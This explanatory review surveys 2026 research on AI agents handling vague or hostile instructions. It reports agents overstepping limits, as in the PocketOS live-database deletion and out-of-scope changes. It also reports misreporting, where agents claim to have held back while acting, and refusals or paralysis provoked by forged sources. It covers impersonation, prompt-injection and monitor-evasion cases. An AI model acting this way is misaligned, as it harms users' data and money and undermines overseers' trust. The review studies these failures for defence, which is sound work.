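*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 routine maintenance tasks on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each task has a single correct action and 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels) and how precisely they identify the target (four levels). They also vary in whether the work seems to affect a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo. The files and tools stay the same, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

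The agents worked in sealed containers, with nobody to approve their commands. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and checked the log of commands. A run crossed a boundary if the agent changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task required. A run was a safe success if the agent took only the correct action.

| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs with an action |
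|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

The study's headline boundary-crossing rate of 55.8% to 67.8% counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The choice of denominator matters most for DeepSeek V4. When it acted, it crossed a boundary no more often than the other models did, but it had the most runs with a crossing because it so rarely stopped instead of acting.

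Ji and colleagues also pooled the results to compare the clearest and vaguest wording. The last row compares a contained system with a shared one.

| What the wording changed | Acted | Safe success when it acted | Wrong target when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, clear to vague | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% |
| Target, clear to vague | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% |
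| Possible damage, low to high | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% |

The agents did by far the most damage when the instruction was vague about the target. If the user asked them to remove "the old one" and several objects matched, they tended to pick a plausible one and act on it. They did better when the action was vague but the target was uniquely named, because the target often makes the intended action easy to guess.

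Hints that a mistake would have serious consequences made almost no difference. This part of the test was weaker than the others because it had only two levels, but the result was similar for all five agents.

How often agents exceeded the permitted scope also varied with the type of task. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that change one object, such as closing an issue or deleting a build file. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure, where changing a shared setting affects much more than the object the user named.

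These figures don't predict how often accidents happen in companies. Real operators often approve commands, and their knowledge of their systems could settle what an instruction means. The benchmark also accepts only one correct action per task, so it may have marked down a few reasonable alternatives.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing.

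The agent found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single nine-second call removed the live data and the backups stored with it.

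When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but a wrong guess about the volume would explain what happened.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and agrees that no one told the agent to delete a database. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays deletions made this way for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

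Ji and colleagues cite the incident as an example of an instruction that didn't enforce its scope. That is only part of the explanation, because the agent apparently knew that its task concerned staging. It didn't know which environments used the volume, which mattered only once it proposed the deletion. A detector that checked the original request would probably have found nothing wrong, so the check has to run again before each risky action.

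### Finished work that breaks a rule

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which the agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended harm along the way. Such harm is easy to miss because the user sees the finished task and has no reason to look further.

AM-Bench (Huang and colleagues) measures a related problem by scoring completion and compliance separately. It has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, or 20,160 runs in total. An agent completes a task if it produces the required result through the required steps. It complies if it obeys every rule in the complete version, including any left out of the version it received.

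| Version | Completed | Complied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Across the two versions with unclear constraints, compliance fell by an average of 73.0 percentage points, while completion fell by only 2.1. A company that tracked only completed tasks would hardly notice the drop in compliance. When constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

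In one task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. It also has a tool that opens a "readiness profile" containing private account details, which it doesn't need.

| Version | What the request tells the agent | How the tool's description presents the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | Not to open protected profiles | Private and unnecessary |
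| Ambiguous constraints | To decide whether it needs the profile, and not to retrieve clearly secret material | Used to confirm the limits of the final submission |
| Missing constraints | To use any readiness material that looks useful | The readiness profile for this task |

In the last version, the request practically invites the agent to open the profile, so the 4.7% compliance rate is weak evidence of the agents' judgement. The 46.6% rate for ambiguous constraints is better evidence, because those requests still contained a restriction and the agents had to work out that it covered a tool with a harmless-sounding description.

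The low completion rates for unclear goals are also easy to misread. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal names the file and some forbidden material but contains no request, so an agent that doesn't count the lines has done nothing wrong.

Models that did well with complete instructions didn't always do well with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models on the complete versions, but the two lowest average rates across the other six versions.

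### Ordinary requests that end in harm

Two studies that first appeared in February 2026 looked for harmless requests that lead agents to cause harm. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. They started with 66 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and small changes to the instruction that would make them more likely. Other models checked that the new wording was realistic and still harmless. An agent then tried the task, and if it did no harm, the software revised the wording and ran the agent again, for up to ten rounds.

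In one example, the user wanted an account with limited access to a computer. The agent changed the login settings for the whole machine instead of just that account, so anyone could try to log in with a password. Another common error was deleting too much after a vague request to clean up files.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found a harmful run for 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. The original tasks had caused no harm in repeated runs. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 85.0% and 86.7% on a smaller sample.

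These rates don't show how often ordinary users run into trouble, because the software was searching for wording that would cause it. Human reviewers also confirmed only about 80% of the harmful runs they checked. The same wording often worked on other agents, which is better evidence of a general weakness. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven more agents, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions, depending on the agent, caused harm in at least one of three attempts.

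*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 simulated tasks to compare harmless requests with attacks. In one task, the user asks the agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" and pay with the card the team used last time. The request doesn't say who the product leads are, and the account has several saved cards. The agent in the example booked the seats anyway.

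On tasks like this, where the danger is a false assumption, the models behaved safely in 7.35% of runs on average, compared with 27% to 39% for the benchmark's five types of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in about 96% of the runs with attacks but only 5.9% of those with false assumptions. Recognising hostility and recognising missing information therefore seem to be separate abilities.

The 5.9% score may not be very stable, since the same model scored 60% when the researchers reran ten of the cases for another experiment. The reviewers also removed cases they thought were too easy, so the benchmark is harder than everyday work.

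Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem, but more specific training may help. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in a simulated sandbox on requests with no attacker, including underspecified ones. The models scored poorly despite earlier safety training. Training them on this kind of failure made them much safer, and 84% of the improvement remained after further training to make them more helpful.

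### Whose request counts

An instruction can be clear but come from someone with no right to give it. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reported on an experiment that gave several agents email accounts, stored memory, control of a virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

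The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave the researcher 124 records, mostly unrelated to them, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to share a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

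Ash also had trouble recognising its owner. A researcher changed their display name to the owner's, and Ash refused their requests because the account's user ID had not changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash accepted the name without checking the ID, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the agent asks the wrong person. A non-owner asked the agent Ash to delete an email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up. It asked the non-owner to confirm before going ahead. The reset cut Ash off from its mailbox but left the email on the provider's server.

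In another test, two agents received an email claiming that someone had hijacked their owner's accounts, and they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account. They correctly concluded that the claim was false, but a hijacker would have given the same reassuring answer.

These are individual cases, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. The agents also ran on OpenClaw, and the set-up went against the guidance for that software, which is not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. But an AI office assistant with a public email address would face a similar problem, because anyone can write to it.

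### What a detector could look for

An ambiguous instruction may contain no suspicious text, so a detector has to compare the request with the agent's environment and proposed action. The benchmarks described here measure what agents do and don't provide true or false positive rates for a separate detector, but they suggest several things one could check.

The simplest check is to count the matching targets. Before the office assistant emails the contract, the harness can search the address book for "Dana". If it finds nobody, information is missing, and if it finds two people, the assistant is about to choose between them. Ordinary code can do the same for files or saved payment cards. UnderSpecBench suggests that this check would be especially useful, because vague targets caused so many wrong actions. The list of matches also gives the agent a specific question to ask. But counting will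 raise false alarms when earlier messages make it obvious which Dana the user means. It would also have missed the problem at PocketOS, where the agent had identified a single volume but was wrong about who used it.

A detector could also trace where each detail of an action came from. A recipient has a basis if the user named it or a trusted record links it to the task, but it's a guess if the model picked it from several candidates. The access token at PocketOS would have stood out because it came from a file unrelated to the task. For this check, the harness would need the same provenance records that help it decide how far to trust a stored memory.

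When a request contains an ambiguous verb, a language model could list the plausible readings and the tool calls each would require. The ambiguity matters only if those calls would have different effects. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases with verbs such as "finalize", which can mean several operations. None of the models pointed out the ambiguity, but they happened to choose the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". A model that overlooks the second reading while doing the task may also overlook it when asked to list the possibilities, so this check might work better with a different model or a prepared list of risky verbs.

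An unstated permission is harder to detect because the instruction can read as complete without it. In AM-Bench, agents with unclear context used about 62% more tokens than agents with complete instructions, partly because they looked through more sources, so a long search may be a warning sign. Agents with missing constraints used only 29% more tokens and finished just as many tasks. A detector therefore has to check whether the action itself would open private data, delete something, widen access or change a shared setting. If so, it can check whether the user asked for that effect or clearly needs it. Flagging every deletion would be simpler, but it would also block a user's request to delete a particular file.

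The detector also needs the requester's identity. A display name is easy to copy, so the harness should compare the sender's permanent account ID with a stored list of people and the requests each may make. This check would have exposed the false owner in Ash's private channel, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who had taken over the real owner's account.

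## Choosing whether to proceed, ask, refuse or raise an alarm

When the office assistant finds two Danas in the address book, or a detector flags an email, the agent must choose whether to carry on, ask the user, decline the task or warn someone. A wrong action does damage, but a needless question wastes the user's time, a needless refusal leaves work undone, and too many alarms teach people to ignore them. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

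### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer, called the value of information, exceeds the cost of asking:

value of information = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure which Dana the user means. Sending the contract to the right Dana gains 1, and doing nothing gains 0. Sending it to the other Dana, a buyer at a rival firm, loses 20. Asking loses 0.5 because it takes the user's time and annoys them. Sending the contract now is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so doing nothing is better. If the user says which Dana they mean, the assistant can send the contract to the right one and gain 1 instead of 0. That gain is more than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the assistant should ask.

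If both Danas are colleagues and a mistake would subtract only 1, sending the contract now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Knowing which Dana the user meant would add only 0.2, so the assistant should send the contract without asking.

| Cost of a mistake | Sending now is worth | Best option without asking | The answer is worth | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Send (0.8) | 0.2 | Send |
| 4 | 0.5 | Send (0.5) | 0.5 | Either |
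| 9 | 0 | Either (0) | 1 | Ask |
| 20 | −1.1 | Do nothing (0) | 1 | Ask |

The assistant is 90% sure in every row, so if it asked only when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold, it would respond the same way each time. The calculation also covers refusal. If the user were on a plane and the loss from asking were greater than 1, the assistant should leave the contract unsent and explain why in the case where a mistake would mean a loss of 20.

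*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each item. It then proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each answer, the model re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given it, and the software calculates how good the best action would then be. The question's value is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth that burden.

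The researchers tested this method on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness from a patient's messages, choosing a flight, and shopping online from a vague request. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. When a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, the agent kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Just telling the model to ask when it needed to was less reliable.

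The procedure did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each question carried a penalty of 0.20, and the procedure scored −0.96 on average, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the procedure shouldn't do worse than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

Someone also has to decide how bad each outcome would be. Dong and colleagues set these values for each task, but few companies have written down how bad it would be to send a contract to the wrong Dana. An attacker can also manipulate the probabilities. A convincing forged invoice might lead the assistant to assign a 99% probability to the account number being correct, and the rule would recommend paying. For payments and other consequential actions, the estimate should therefore depend on where the information came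 from as well as the model's confidence.

### Choosing the question

A question is informative if its answer rules out many possibilities. Information gain measures this as the expected fall in uncertainty. If the two Danas are equally likely, asking which one the user means gains one bit, because the answer halves the possibilities. If the assistant is also considering eight equally likely subject lines for the email, asking about the subject line gains three bits. But the user would rather be asked which Dana they mean, so information gain is a good guide only when the agent measures uncertainty about something that matters.

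Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions that reveal the user's goal. During training, the software knows the true goal, *G*, written out as *L* tokens. It scores a question *Q* and its answer *A* by how much they raise the model's estimate of the probability of that goal, given the conversation so far, *x*:

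score = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

Asking nothing scores zero, and a question that makes the true goal seem less likely scores below zero. The simulated user gives details only in reply to a specific, relevant question, because otherwise the model could earn high scores with general requests for more information.

The researchers tested the model on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Across five agents, it raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. They also trained a version on another model's ratings of its questions instead of on information gain. In one comparison, this version did as well as the first on shop tasks, the kind it had trained on. On airline tasks, the first version raised the success rate from 14.3% without questions to 17.3%, but the second lowered it to 8.0%, so questions that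 another model rates highly evidently don't always help the agent.

### Asking the user or looking it up

An agent can often get the information it needs by checking its environment instead of asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified the information an agent needed at 19,022 steps from τ-bench. In 89.1% of cases, it was in the database, the company's policies or something else the agent could check. The other 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. These shares come from simulated customer service, where the agent has a complete database to search, so an assistant in a disorganised office might need to ask the user more often.

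Prour decides where to look for missing information by sampling several interpretations of the user's goal and estimating what the agent would do next under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, only the user can clarify the goal. If the action remains uncertain even when the goal is fixed, the agent needs more facts. The total uncertainty about the next action is the sum of the uncertainty due to differing interpretations and the uncertainty that remains once the goal is fixed.

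Here is how that would work for the office assistant with two equally likely interpretations:

| Situation | Disagreement between interpretations | Uncertainty within each interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user might mean either Dana | 1 bit | 0 | Ask the user |
| The user means Dana Reyes, but she has two saved addresses, equally likely to be current | 0 | 1 bit | Check the staff directory |
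| Both interpretations lead to the same email to the same address | 0 | 0 | Send |

When both kinds of uncertainty are high, Prour asks the user first, because the answer may change what the agent needs to look up. It checks with read-only tools, so a check can't do any damage.

Prour completed 28.17% of τ-bench tasks on average, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. The agent ran on a small model and still failed most tasks, so choosing the right source removed only some of its errors.

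τ-bench has no attackers. With a doubtful claim such as the printing firm's change of bank, the agent also has to check a source that an attacker can't write to.

### Asking in time

The value of an answer also changes as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 incomplete instructions from three benchmarks and more than 6,000 runs. They supplied the missing information at set points, defined as percentages of the number of actions the agent needed with complete instructions, so the results don't depend on whether the agent asked. The table shows, for one benchmark, the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed.

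| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, such as which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An agent that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but an agent that learned it after 30% lost most of the benefit. The tasks took six to 20 actions, so 10% is the first or second action. Early information about inputs helped less than early information about the goal, but it still helped a little until about halfway through the task. The groups were small, some with as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

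In the paper's tests of missing constraints on a programming benchmark, the agent's probability of success was 0.68 when it learned the constraint 90% of the way through the task, compared with 0.56 when it never did. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, but the averages suggest that an agent can ask often and still ask too late.

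These tests measured whether the agent finished the task. To prevent harm, an agent has to ask before the first action it can't undo, whenever that comes. It also can't ask everything at the start, because some doubts arise only during the work, as they did at PocketOS.

### What questions would repair

Even good answers help only if the agent asks. Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to those questions would have helped. If a run contained a question, they replaced its result with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the instructions were complete. They left the other runs unchanged.

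| Unclear part of the task | Estimated gain in tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|
| Goal | 15.3 points |
| Context | 8.1 points |
| Constraints | About 3 points |

The largest gain, 24.1 points, came when the goal was missing. These agents had mostly left the work unfinished, and an answer would have let them complete it. When constraints were unclear, an answer would have raised the share of runs that obeyed every rule by only 4.5 points, to about 30%. The agents seldom asked about constraints, probably because they could finish the task without asking.

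The estimate assumes the best case for each question, in which the user supplies everything missing and the agent then works as well as it would have with complete instructions. But it covers only the questions these agents asked, and agents might ask more in a different harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks by changing the harness, without changing the model.

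### Knowing when not to act

An agent that asks about everything would score well on a test that contained only unclear requests, so *AgentAbstain* uses 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and decline or ask about the other. The two versions differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or a record that contradicts the request. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random can't score above 25%.

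The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of those it shouldn't have. Opus was more cautious, acting correctly on 76.5% and holding back on 79.0%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% and held back on 59.1%. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2026, so later models may do better.

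The models did best when they lacked a tool they needed, getting 67% of pairs right on average, and worst when sources contradicted each other, getting 28% right. They were no more likely to hold back when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a wrong report.

The way an agent fails also matters. This is what the agents did on the tasks they should have declined:

| Action | What the agent told the user | Share of runs |
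|---|---|---|
| Held back | Refused or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Gave no clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Raised no objection | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | Claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last group is the smallest but the most dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out.

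When the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Better searching therefore wouldn't have helped in most of these failures. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

### Responses between carrying on and stopping

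A suspicious document doesn't always force a choice between using it and abandoning the task. If the printing firm's invoice arrives with something odd in it, the harness has at least four options:

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the suspect passage and continue | Delete a hidden order to forward the client list, then process the invoice | It may remove something useful, and the user may never learn of the attack |
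| Quarantine the content | Keep the new bank details from the agent until somebody confirms them | Work that needs the details has to wait |
| Stop the task | Pay nothing, because both the sender and the account are in doubt | A false alarm leaves a real bill unpaid |
| Tell the user | Name the email, quote the odd passage and give its position | It takes the user's attention |

The harness can raise an alarm alongside any of the other responses, and usually should after deleting content, because an attacker who has failed once may try again by another route. A report is much more useful if it shows the suspicious passage, such as a line of white text below the signature, than if it only labels the email unsafe. The user can then spot a false alarm or warn colleagues who received the same email.

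Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses several of these responses. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans whatever the agent's tools return. If the text looks like an attack, the harness adds a warning that the agent should treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. A second model checks risky actions before they run. When it blocks one, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. The harness escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

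False alarms do little harm under this arrangement, because the agent usually tries another method. The checking model has a fast first stage that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags, and it cut that rate to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

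### Screening triggered by suspicion

Checking every step costs time, so some researchers have tried checking only when the agent is suspicious. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spider-Sense*, instruct the agent to watch for risk in the user's request, its own plan, its proposed actions and the results of its tools. One of their examples is a clinical agent that looks up patient records. An attacker has tampered with the tool's output, adding a line of code that would load an unknown program. The defence then works like this:

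1. The agent notices that the output looks odd, pauses, and wraps it in a special marker.
2. The harness converts the marked text into a vector and compares it with a library of known attacks on tool results. A close match would settle the matter immediately.
3. This text isn't close enough to any known attack, so the harness retrieves the most similar ones and gives them to a language model along with the text.
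4. The model reasons that a patient record has no need to load a program, and that the line resembles known attacks.
5. The agent receives this verdict and can accept the text, clean it or reject it. Here it rejects the text and stops before running anything.

The researchers tested this on their own benchmark, which includes 153 harmless cases designed to look like attacks. The table compares Spider-Sense with the unprotected agent and with AGrail, a defence that checks every step.

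| Agent | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | None | 45.5% | 35.3% | 21.6 s |
| Qwen-max | AGrail | 33.0% | 24.9% | 103.9 s |
| Qwen-max | Spider-Sense | 13.6% | 10.4% | 23.4 s |
| Claude 3.5 | None | 35.2% | 51.4% | 30.5 s |
| Claude 3.5 | AGrail | 32.6% | 38.2% | 121.4 s |
| Claude 3.5 | Spider-Sense | 9.5% | 19.1% | 41.7 s |

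The paper's headline figure of 8.3% extra delay applies only to Qwen-max. With Claude 3.5, the delay was 37%, still far below AGrail's. Removing the fast comparison left the system about as safe but much slower, while removing the reasoning step made it much less accurate. Turning off the agent's monitoring of its own actions raised the attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points.

Spider-Sense is weakest at its first step, because a document that doesn't seem suspicious never reaches the later checks. In Yang and colleagues' tests of malicious skill files, coding agents often followed a hostile step without objecting, and such attacks might get past Spider-Sense too. Its agent also makes the final decision after reading the hostile text, whereas Claude Code's harness can block an action regardless of what the agent decides. For a payment or a deletion, a check that always runs is probably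 worth the delay.

### When people stop reading the questions

Every method that asks the user depends on the user thinking about the answer. Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

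An experiment described in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them only that it was a coding study. Once per session, the software replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

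Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. The testers may also have been careless because they weren't risking their own files, but that explains the drop from 17% to 5% less well, since it was true throughout the session.

Asking is worth less when the user is inattentive. Suppose the assistant asks permission to send the contract, a mistake would cost 20, and the user always approves a correct recipient but catches a wrong one only 13.6% of the time. Sending the contract after approval is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 20, or about −0.83, which is worse than doing nothing even before the cost of asking. With these numbers, the user would have to catch more than 80% of mistakes for asking to be worthwhile. The catch rate comes from a different kind of task, but the calculation shows why an approval shouldn't count as proof that an action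 is safe.

People don't respond to every question this way. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans leave more room for disagreement, but they also give the user something to judge. One question about a whole task may therefore protect the user better than 50 about its steps. A question that requires a choice, such as which of two Danas should get the contract, is also harder to answer without thinking.

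Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group, recommends that agents ask for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Fewer prompts would help, but the agent would then have to choose better which actions need confirmation.

### Attacks that make an agent stop

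Some attackers want only to stop the agent from working, and they can exploit its caution by provoking refusals, endless checking or false alarms.

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that made agents repeat actions until they ran out of steps, or do harmless things unrelated to the task. In several scenarios, the agents failed more than 80% of the time. An affected agent could also pass the problem to others. Asking a language model to detect the attacks didn't work well, because the repeated actions looked harmless. The agents ran on models that are now very old, and the attacks were strongest when they altered the user's own instructions, which an attacker who can only email the assistant can't do.

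*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer way attackers can cause refusals in agents that research questions on the web. The study placed forged documents among genuine search results while an automated attacker kept improving the forgeries. It measured how often an agent accepted the false evidence and how often the agent refused to answer because the forged and genuine documents conflicted (the "paralysis rate"). With four of the five models tested, the improved forgeries caused refusal much more often than acceptance. Telling the agents about known attack strategies reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

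AgentAbstain credits an agent that declines to act when its sources conflict, while Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a successful attack. Both scoring choices are reasonable. Refusing is better than giving a false answer, but if one forged page can cause a refusal, an attacker can easily shut down a research service. An agent could do better by reporting the conflict, identifying which sources it has reason to trust, and finishing any part of the task that doesn't depend on the disputed fact.

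An attacker who wants to stop an agent's work can exploit the limits that protect the agent. If a session stops after three blocked actions in a row, the attacker can stop it by provoking three consecutive blocks. When Claude Code runs without a user present, reaching the limit ends the process. This is still safer than letting the agent try indefinitely, but a company that depends on unattended agents needs a way to set aside the document that caused the blocks and resume the work.

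An attacker could also exploit alarm fatigue by sending, say, fifty clumsy hostile emails. Each might trigger a correct alarm, but the user might learn to dismiss the next one. Grouping similar alarms into a single report would reduce that risk and use less of the user's time.

### Wording the question

Even a user who reads carefully can make the wrong decision if the assistant's question repeats the attacker's story. Suppose a forged email says that the printing firm has moved to a new bank and will charge a late fee unless it is paid today. The assistant might ask, "The printing firm has updated its bank details. Shall I pay the new account today to avoid a late fee?" The user would probably say yes, because the question presents the attacker's claim as fact and repeats the attacker's deadline.

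A better question would separate what the assistant knows from the email's claims: "An email received this morning asks for payment to an account we haven't used before. Our last 12 payments went to a different account, and nothing outside the email confirms the change. Should I hold the payment while you call the firm on the number in your contacts?" The user can then see where the claim came from and how to check it, and can easily choose to wait.

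The harness can fill in most of the question from its own records, including the recipient, the amount, the source of the account number and any difference from earlier payments. It shouldn't leave the whole question to the model that read the hostile email. Claude Code's action checker follows a similar principle, receiving the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. Including them along with the tools' output made the checker worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions.

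Removing that text means the checker can't tell whether the agent found an account number in a document or made it up, which a person deciding about a payment needs to know. The question should therefore include the source of the number and, if the wording matters, a short quotation clearly marked as the sender's claim. It also has to go to somebody with the authority to decide. Ash asked for confirmation before it reset its email, but it asked somebody who didn't have that authority.

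## What fixed limits on the agent stop, and what they let through

A structural defence limits what untrusted text can make an agent do, without judging whether the text is hostile. If the office assistant has no way to send the client list to a stranger, even a persuasive email can't make it do so. In published tests, the strictest designs stopped every attack that needed a forbidden action. But they often reduce the number of tasks the agent can finish, and they do little to prevent harm through permitted actions.

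### Scaffolding and security

Most agents already have a lot of structure around the model, which might include a planner and several specialists that divide the work, a fixed format for answers (a schema), and a memory module. This structure organises the work but doesn't protect the agent by itself. A planner that revises its plan after each email can also revise it to suit a hostile one, and a schema with a field for an account number will accept a forged number.

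The harness can use the same parts as a defence by blocking a route from untrusted text to a harmful action. For example, it might make the planner commit to a list of tool calls before reading any email, then reject any call not on the list, so that a hostile email can't add a step.

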